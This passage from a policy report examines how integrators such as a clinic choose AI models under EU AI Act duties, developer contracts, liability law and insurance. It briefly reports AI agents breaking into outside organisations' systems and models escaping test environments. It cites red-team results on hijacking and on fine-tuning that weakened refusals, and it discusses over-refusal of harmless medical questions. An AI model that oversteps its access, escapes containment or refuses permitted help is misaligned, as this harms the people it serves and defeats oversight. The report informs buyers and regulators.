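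Some of the rows that would help the clinic most are only for the authorities. They can find out what the developer designed the training to optimise, how it looked for biases in the data, and which subjects and languages the data covers. They can also get evidence that a model is authentic, such as a code calculated from its files, which the clinic could have used to check that it was running the version it had tested.

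The form has no rows on jailbreaks, over-refusal or long conversations. A developer could complete every row meant for integrators for GPT-4o without warning FoloToy that the model might discuss sex with a child, unless the section on intended or restricted uses mentioned it.

### Asking for more

Developers that sign the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) promise to give integrators information beyond what the code's documentation form covers, if integrators request it and need it to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations. This is the code's best provision for a careful buyer. Developers must normally answer within 14 days, although they can protect trade secrets.

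The clinic's supplier could send the same questions to every developer on its shortlist:

- Which exact version did you test, and were your filters on?
- How often did this tier give unsafe medical advice, including late in a conversation?
- How often did it refuse harmless medical questions?
- In which languages, and for which ages, did you test it?
- Which safeguards will we get through our chosen host?
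- What has changed since the previous version?

Once the answers arrived two weeks later, the supplier could drop a weak candidate before paying a doctor to read any conversations. The commitment covers information a developer already has, and doesn't clearly oblige it to run new tests. But learning that a developer hasn't run a particular test is still useful to the supplier when a rival developer has.

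Developers that sign must also update their documentation when they release new versions of a model, and keep the old documents until ten years after the model's release. They only have to give integrators the latest documentation, so the clinic should save a copy of whatever it relied on when it chose its model.

The law gives less help to users of open-weight models. Article 53 exempts developers from the documentation duty if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. A clinic that downloads a small exempt model has to supply its own filters and monitoring, but has no right to this documentation from the developer.

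If the maker of a medical fine-tune counts as the provider of a new model, the code limits its documentation to the changes it made. The form requires the maker to name the original model, so a buyer can look up that model's documentation separately, but neither set of documents has to show how fine-tuning affected the original model's refusals.

### Who has signed

The Commission announced 26 early signatories in August 2025, according to Kroet (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which doesn't include the 14-day promise to integrators.

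Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't on the list. They still have to comply with the Act and, unless an exemption applies, show the Commission in some other way that they do. But a business that builds on Llama or Qwen can't hold the model's developer to the code's deadline. All three companies scored below average in the Transparency Index, and their open-weight models are among those integrators are most likely to consider.

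Signing the code mainly benefits the developer. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more predictable enforcement, focused on whether they follow the code. Signing doesn't prove that a developer has obeyed the law.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models and order changes. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

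The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, sees the requests as a sign that the office expects developers to have their documentation ready. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

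The EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none, although the AI Act requires one. The documents that only integrators see may also be inadequate.

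*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, and that it is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape a test environment. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices. It also describes an open letter calling on the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. The signatories want regulators to verify what developers tell them, because the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations.

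The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the extra duties on the most advanced models as aimed at large-scale harm, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Starting with hacking and stolen models makes sense for a small regulator, but it does little for a clinic, because a developer could manage all of these risks well and still sell a model that gives bad advice about babies with fevers.

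Integrators can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to report a developer that breaks its duties, including the duty to inform them. They have to explain why they qualify to complain, give reasons and identify themselves, although the Commission promises confidentiality. A small software company may hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on. If several integrators reported that a developer had ignored the same question about safety results, the AI Office would at least know that the minimum list of information for integrators was too short.

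### Guidance from other bodies

Partnership on AI's guidance on who should handle which safety tasks helps the clinic work out whom to ask. If a model fine-tuned for medical use gives unsafe answers, the clinic should question whoever fine-tuned it as well as the original developer. But the guidance doesn't rank models or set a minimum result, so two models whose makers followed it equally well could still behave very differently with patients.

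Government guidance has the same limit. NIST's 2024 *Generative AI Profile* suggests about 200 actions for managing risks. A clinic could use it to check that it hasn't forgotten a type of risk, but not to choose between Haiku and Luna. The UK's 2025 code of practice on AI cyber security comes a little closer to a selection rule. Under the code, a business that uses a poorly documented model should be able to justify the decision, which gives buyers a reason to prefer the better documented of two similar models.

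Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, also from 2024, proposes that developers disclose safety information in a standard way, much like food labels, including test results, known limitations and intended uses. Buyers could compare two models' labels only if the developers had used the same tests. Otherwise the labels would look comparable when they weren't, like the two hijacking results for Haiku 4.5.

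Public bodies that test models give businesses the most help in choosing one. For example, a business choosing between DeepSeek's R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 would find CAISI's hijacking results very useful. But CAISI has concentrated on leading models and on dangers that matter to governments, so a clinic won't find a comparison of how cheap models answer parents' questions.

### Would anyone read it?

Businesses already have more documents than they read, and new ones may only give developers something to cite after a failure. Few of the builders Gao and colleagues interviewed mentioned studying a model's documentation, and a longer system card seems unlikely to sway someone who trusts the supplier's reputation.

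Even a clear, public warning can fail. Nabla built its medical tool on Whisper despite OpenAI's advice. It may have read the warning and decided that fine-tuning and clinicians' checks were enough. In that case, a longer warning wouldn't have changed its decision, but figures on how often Whisper invents text during pauses might have.

The objection is much weaker against short documents. The EU form recommends 20 words on a model's architecture and up to 200 on its intended uses, so a busy person could read the integrators' rows in a few minutes, but they would learn almost nothing about safety. Adding a few numbers would fix much of this. The example label below covers two Claude tiers, using results from Anthropic and, in the last row, from Kelly and colleagues.

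| | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 82.6% | 79.5% |
| Hijacked within 15 attempts | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Simple questions right all 16 times | 41.6% | 63.0% |

A buyer could see that paying for Opus gets them more consistency and resistance to hijacking, but not more refusals of harmful requests. A buyer whose product never reads outside material can ignore the third row. A clinic would want two more rows, one for unsafe medical advice given late in a conversation and one for refusals of harmless medical questions.

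The label can be useful even if some businesses never read it. A software supplier that serves hundreds of clinics needs only one employee to read it, and a hosting service could let customers filter its catalogue by the figures on the label. Journalists and rival developers would read it too, so a developer with an embarrassing result would have a reason to improve the model before the next release.

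## Which contract terms and laws decide who answers for a poor match?

If the clinic's chatbot gives a parent dangerous advice, the clinic will probably bear most of the loss under the contract that came with the model. Developers sell access on standard terms that a small business accepts with a click, and those terms make the customer responsible for deciding whether the model suits the job.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the customer to judge whether replies are appropriate for its use and whether a person should review them first. OpenAI's services agreement does the same, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) leave the customer to choose suitable safety settings. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that also makes users responsible for deciding whether the software is appropriate.

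A warranty is an enforceable promise about what the buyer is getting. Anthropic gives none about the quality of its models' replies and expressly rules out "fitness for a particular purpose", meaning suitability for the buyer's intended use. OpenAI promises only that its services will match their documentation in all important respects. Software under the Apache licence comes "as is", without a warranty.

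The terms differ much more on what customers may build. The table draws on the terms above, as well as Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and *Service terms* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google's Gemini API | gpt-oss licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice for an individual | A qualified person must review it first | Needs "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional | Prohibited | No rule |
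| Products for children | Allowed, with extra requirements | Must not expose minors to unsuitable content | Prohibited if under-18s are likely to use them | No rule |
| An agent's actions | Customer must keep them within the policy | Customer is responsible | Customer is solely responsible | No rule |

### Can the clinic build its chatbot at all?

Google's terms rule out the clinic's chatbot twice over, because it would give medical advice and teenagers would probably use it. (These terms cover the Gemini API. Google Cloud sells Gemini under separate terms, so a buyer has to check the ones for its own route.)

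Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Under the policy, it is high-risk to use a person's symptoms to decide how urgently they need care. A qualified person must review that advice, and be able to change it, before the patient sees it. But the clinic wants an out-of-hours chatbot because nobody qualified is on duty then. It would also have to keep reviewing such replies after a successful pilot.

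OpenAI's rules are less definite. They ban automating high-stakes medical actions without human review, but it is unclear whether telling a parent to wait until morning counts as an action. OpenAI also says its services aren't intended for diagnosing or treating any condition.

The clinic could still build a useful product under Anthropic's rules, and a safer one than it had in mind. Those rules exempt general information and fixed rules that don't let the model make judgements about the individual. The chatbot could explain fevers in general, ordinary software could show the emergency number when needed, and a nurse on call could answer questions about a particular child.

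A business that reads the terms early can therefore avoid some mismatches before it tests anything. But a rule does little if nobody checks who is signing up. Google's terms forbid products likely to attract children, but Google asked PIRG's fake toy company almost no questions. A ban enforced this loosely may do more to protect the developer in court than to protect children.

### How little a buyer can recover

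Anthropic limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's limit is similar, with exceptions such as gross negligence. Both companies also exclude liability for indirect losses such as lost profits. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that OpenAI kept the limit and the exclusion in its terms dated January 2026.

If the clinic handles 1,000 conversations a month, each about as long as its test conversations, a year's use would cost $960 with GPT-6 Astra and $9.60 with GPT-6 Luna. Under the contract, the clinic could normally recover no more than that amount from OpenAI, so it could recover almost nothing if it chose the cheapest tier.

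An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's costs if a third party sues them. Anthropic and OpenAI both indemnify customers against claims that the service infringed somebody's intellectual property, but neither does so for a patient's injury. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement also requires customers to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the applications they build. If a patient sued OpenAI over the clinic's chatbot, the clinic could have to cover OpenAI's costs. Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity, mainly for claims about the customer's own data or breaches of its usage rules.

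OpenAI stops protecting a customer against intellectual property claims if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. The contract therefore already gives customers a reason to set up the model carefully, but only for claims over copyright and similar rights.

Buyers get even less protection with preview models. Google Cloud can change or withdraw these models without notice, offers no indemnity for them and accepts at most $25,000 in liability. The *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* restrict them to evaluation and testing unless Google has listed an exception, as it has for Gemini 3 Flash. A business that sees a new model at the top of a ranking should check whether it is allowed to sell a product built on that model.

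### Responsible for testing, but not free to test

The contracts make customers responsible for judging a model but restrict some of the tests they would need. Anthropic prohibits jailbreaking and prompt injection without its prior authorisation. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and bypassing its safeguards, although it allows evaluation and benchmarking. Google Cloud lets customers run benchmark tests themselves but not through a third party.

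The clinic can still ask a model about feverish babies. But it might break its contract if it hired a security firm to try to hijack its booking agent, so it should get written permission first. Developers have these rules because an attacker could otherwise claim to be testing. They could solve much of the problem by giving every business customer standing permission to attack its own product within stated limits.

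### Terms that would deal with a mismatch

Six contract terms would address the problem more directly. Negotiations between large customers and developers are private, so most of the objections in this table are ones a developer would probably raise.

| Term | Closest thing in use | Likely objection from developers |
|---|---|---|
| A stated intended use | Separate terms for particular customers | They would share responsibility for products they can't supervise |
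| Safety and refusal rates for a named version | OpenAI's promise to match its documentation | Rates vary with the customer's instructions and users |
| A pinned version and a minimum notice period | Pinned names, with notice that depends on the contract | Old versions tie up hardware and may need urgent fixes |
| A right to retest and leave | OpenAI's exit right after some updates | Customers could walk away from spending commitments |
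| Notice of incidents, both ways | Customers must report compromised accounts | Reports could expose other customers or invite lawsuits |
| Access for auditors | OpenAI's yearly security audit reports | Trade secrets and the risk of leaks |

Developers can write contracts around a particular use, at least when the customer or the risk is important enough. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* are a separate agreement for American schools, and OpenAI grants partners exceptions that cover only an approved use under set conditions. A customer with such an exception should get it in writing. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), express permissions in existing agreements survived that month's rule change.

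No developer's standard terms guarantee a refusal rate. There is a good reason not to guarantee one, since rates depend on the customer's set-up, but the parties could agree on a fixed test instead. The contract might use the clinic's own test conversations and its limits on harmful answers and wrongful refusals. The developer would then be promising a test result, which it can check, rather than the outcome of every patient's conversation.

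If an update materially reduces what OpenAI's service can do, OpenAI notifies the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to give 30 days' notice and leave. That is too short for a clinic that needs 70 days to test a model. The exit right might also not cover an update that made the model more willing to suggest doses, because the service could arguably do more than before. A better clause would cover any significant change in behaviour on the agreed test and let the customer keep the old version until it had finished testing the new one.

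Under the EU's Data Act, Google Cloud must help European customers move a covered service elsewhere and can't charge them for switching. The standard timetable allows 14 days for intake, 30 for starting the move and 30 for migration. This gets the customer's data out, but the customer still has to find a model that behaves as well as the old one.

Incident notices mostly go from customer to provider. A customer must tell Anthropic about a compromised account, but Anthropic's commercial terms don't require it to warn the clinic when another clinic's chatbot recommends a fatal dose. Such a warning would take little effort and could save a life, so a term requiring it may be the easiest of the six to defend.

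Few small businesses can negotiate these terms with OpenAI. They have more influence over the software supplier that sells them the finished product, which can bargain for hundreds of clinics at once. Buyers may also need to ask their lawyers to address the model's behavior in the contract. Katten's *Choose your GenAI model providers, models, and use cases wisely* advises companies to check a model's safety features and its performance on their planned use. But its list of key contract issues covers only ownership, confidentiality, security, liability, warranties and indemnities, and includes nothing specifically about how the model behaves.

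### When the buyer is a government

The US government is large enough to negotiate with AI developers, and in 2026 it tried to stop them from limiting how it used their models. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause for contracts that supply AI.

Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* reports that the draft clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose". The draft would also have overridden conflicting commercial terms, including the vendor's safety policies, and barred systems from refusing work because of a vendor's discretionary policies. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) adds that the draft set requirements for managing changes and for performance, which ordinary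 buyers might also want.

A licence can't remove a refusal trained into a model. To comply, a vendor might have had to supply a different version of the model as well as sign a different contract.

The clause would have bound integrators to terms that could conflict with those of their AI suppliers. Baker Botts describes a 200-person company selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its AI supplier followed every part of the clause, although it had accepted that supplier's terms with a click and couldn't change them. If the supplier banned a use that the government demanded, the company would have to break one of the two contracts.

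The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, wanted the clause to apply only where AI directly produces the contracted work or makes decisions. It also objected to a ban on AI components made or controlled by foreign entities. That ban could have excluded products built on Qwen or GLM-5.2, regardless of their test results.

GSA narrowed the proposed clause in June and invited comments on the revision. The revised clause would cover large language models that process government data, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision would pull back from the "any lawful" licence, protect trade secrets, and give contractors written notice and a chance to fix a breach before losing the contract.

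### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The March draft followed a public fight over the same issue. Anthropic won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the Department of Defense then gave the company an ultimatum to allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk.

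The department argued that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto a lawful operation. A commander also can't plan around a tool whose maker might object halfway through an operation. Anthropic replied that its models weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that surveillance law hadn't caught up with what AI could do with data the government can legally buy.

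The department has a strong argument about who should make policy. No one elected Anthropic, and a government that depended on its judgement would have a real problem. But the reliability argument is about whether the model suits the use, and the developer probably knows more about that than the buyer does. If a developer says its model isn't fit for a use, forcing it to sell the model for that use won't make the model more suitable. The government could reasonably buy from another company, but punishing Anthropic across every agency, including those that wanted help only with paperwork, is much harder to justify.

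Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law.

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both still kept some control over how governments could use their models. Anthropic's November policy bans weapons development, battlefield management and tracking people without their consent, but lets the company tailor limits for particular government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI, which had made its own deal with the Pentagon, requires approval for national security and law enforcement work, and its published principles rule out mass domestic surveillance. Despite strained relations, Anthropic and the government were jointly reviewing applications for Anthropic's most sensitive security tier in December.

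### A company answers for its chatbot

Contracts divide losses between businesses, but they don't bind a customer who never signed them. The best-known case on what a company owes that customer is Moffatt v. Air Canada, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024.

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline didn't give the discount after travel. When Moffatt sued, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and found that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

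Air Canada also pointed out that another page gave the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Telling patients to verify everything may therefore not protect a clinic, even though Anthropic's terms require customers to give their users such a warning.

The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also doesn't establish whether the chatbot's technology was badly chosen, because Moffatt only had to show that the airline had been careless. A company in Air Canada's position could try to recover the money from its supplier, but the limits described above would apply.

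Some American states have reached similar positions by statute. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Utah doesn't let a business avoid liability under the state's consumer protection law by blaming a generative AI system's output. Illinois bans AI from providing therapy, so no choice of model would make an AI therapy product legal there. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024 on AI used in decisions such as hiring. It postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the law with a narrower one due to start in January 2027.

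### When an integrator takes on a provider's duties

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on a system's "provider", usually whoever develops it and puts it on the market under their own name. A software supplier that builds a chatbot on GPT-6 is therefore normally the chatbot's provider, while OpenAI is the model's provider.

Article 25 covers businesses that start with someone else's finished system. Such a business becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it

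- puts its own name on one that is already on the market,
- substantially modifies one, or
- changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

The Act counts systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. If the clinic set up a general office assistant to decide which patients needed an ambulance, the clinic could become the system's provider. It would then need to manage risks, keep technical records and arrange human oversight. The original provider would have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A term such as "not for medical use" may therefore reduce a developer's duties as well as its share of the blame.

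These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus package moves the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A business that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025. Its duties as a provider then cover only the modification.

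Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to that threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a business that retrained all the parameters would have to use roughly 5 trillion to reach it. Cao and colleagues badly weakened the same model's refusals with 1,600 everyday examples, less than a million tokens in total. Computing power is a poor measure of whether a model has become less safe, though it is easy to count and the threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork. Most medical fine-tunes will fall below the threshold.

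### Injuries from defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they weren't careless, and it expressly treats software as a product, including cloud software.

An injured person can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Moffatt's overpriced ticket wouldn't qualify, but a baby's injury from a wrong dose would. Psychological harm to a child from a toy might also qualify, if a doctor could diagnose the condition.

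The family could claim against both the maker of the product and the maker of a defective component, which could include the model's developer. No contract can reduce what they are owed. If the technology makes the case too hard to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. This matters for AI because a family could rarely rerun the conversation with a different model.

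Under the directive, a component's maker also has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the product around it or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. A developer could argue that its model was sound and the toy maker put it in the wrong toy. The toy maker could answer that the model's safeguards failed in long conversations with users of any age. Both arguments have some force in Kumma's case, and a court would have to decide how much of the bear's behaviour came from a defect in the model.

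In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims over her son's death proceed against Character.AI and against Google, which she accused of supplying a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

### Would liability lead to better choices?

A business has a financial reason to buy a safer model if

*q* × *d* × *H* > *C*

where *d* is how much the safer model reduces the yearly chance of a serious injury, *H* is the cost of that injury, *q* is the chance that the business ends up paying, and *C* is the extra yearly cost of the model.

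Moving from Luna to Astra costs the clinic about $950 a year. Suppose the move would lower the chance of a $1 million injury by one in 200. The expected benefit is $5,000, so the clinic ought to switch. But if only one injured patient in ten traces the harm to the chatbot and wins, the clinic's own expected saving is $500, and staying with Luna is cheaper for it. Rules that make harm easier to prove raise this share, *q*, and could change the clinic's decision without requiring it to buy a particular model.

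The case for holding the integrator responsible is that it knows how the model will be used. The clinic knows that parents will write in at night, and it chose the model and the leaflets, and decided whether to pay a nurse. OpenAI can't inspect every product built on its models. If it had to pay for the harm done by every careless integrator, it would raise prices for careful ones too, or ban whole fields of use, as Google has done with medical advice.

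But the developer knows things about the model that the clinic can't see, such as its private test results, and it can fix a fault once for thousands of products. If the developer knew that the model's safeguards weakened in long conversations and didn't tell a toy maker, making only the toy maker pay wouldn't improve the next release.

It would make sense to divide responsibility according to who had the information. The developer would answer for its claims about a named version, for known weaknesses it did not disclose, and for changes it made without notice. The integrator would answer for ignoring a clear warning, failing to test the model on its own users' questions, or using the model in a way the developer had prohibited. A prohibition should protect the developer less if the developer knew that customers were violating it and kept selling to them.

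Pressure from lawsuits would tend to lead developers to make models refuse more, so patients with legitimate questions would get less help. Courts see harmful answers far more often than harmful refusals, because a parent may sue if a model recommends a dangerous dose, but a parent who loses ten minutes when the model refuses to answer will probably never know that the refusal mattered.

### What insurers exclude and require

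Insurers could push businesses towards better choices by asking about the model before agreeing to cover its use. Some are declining to cover AI instead. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion for any use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. A clinic may find out only after an injury that its ordinary policy doesn't cover its chatbot.

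Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI and test the product first. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company checks AI agents against its own standard, which gives a business a reason to fix problems before it applies for cover. Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. For example, the policy might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

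That would help a clinic whose host switched to a compressed copy of the model without notice, but not one that chose the wrong model to begin with. In the second case, the chatbot's performance would not have declined, because its advice about feverish babies would have been wrong from the first day.
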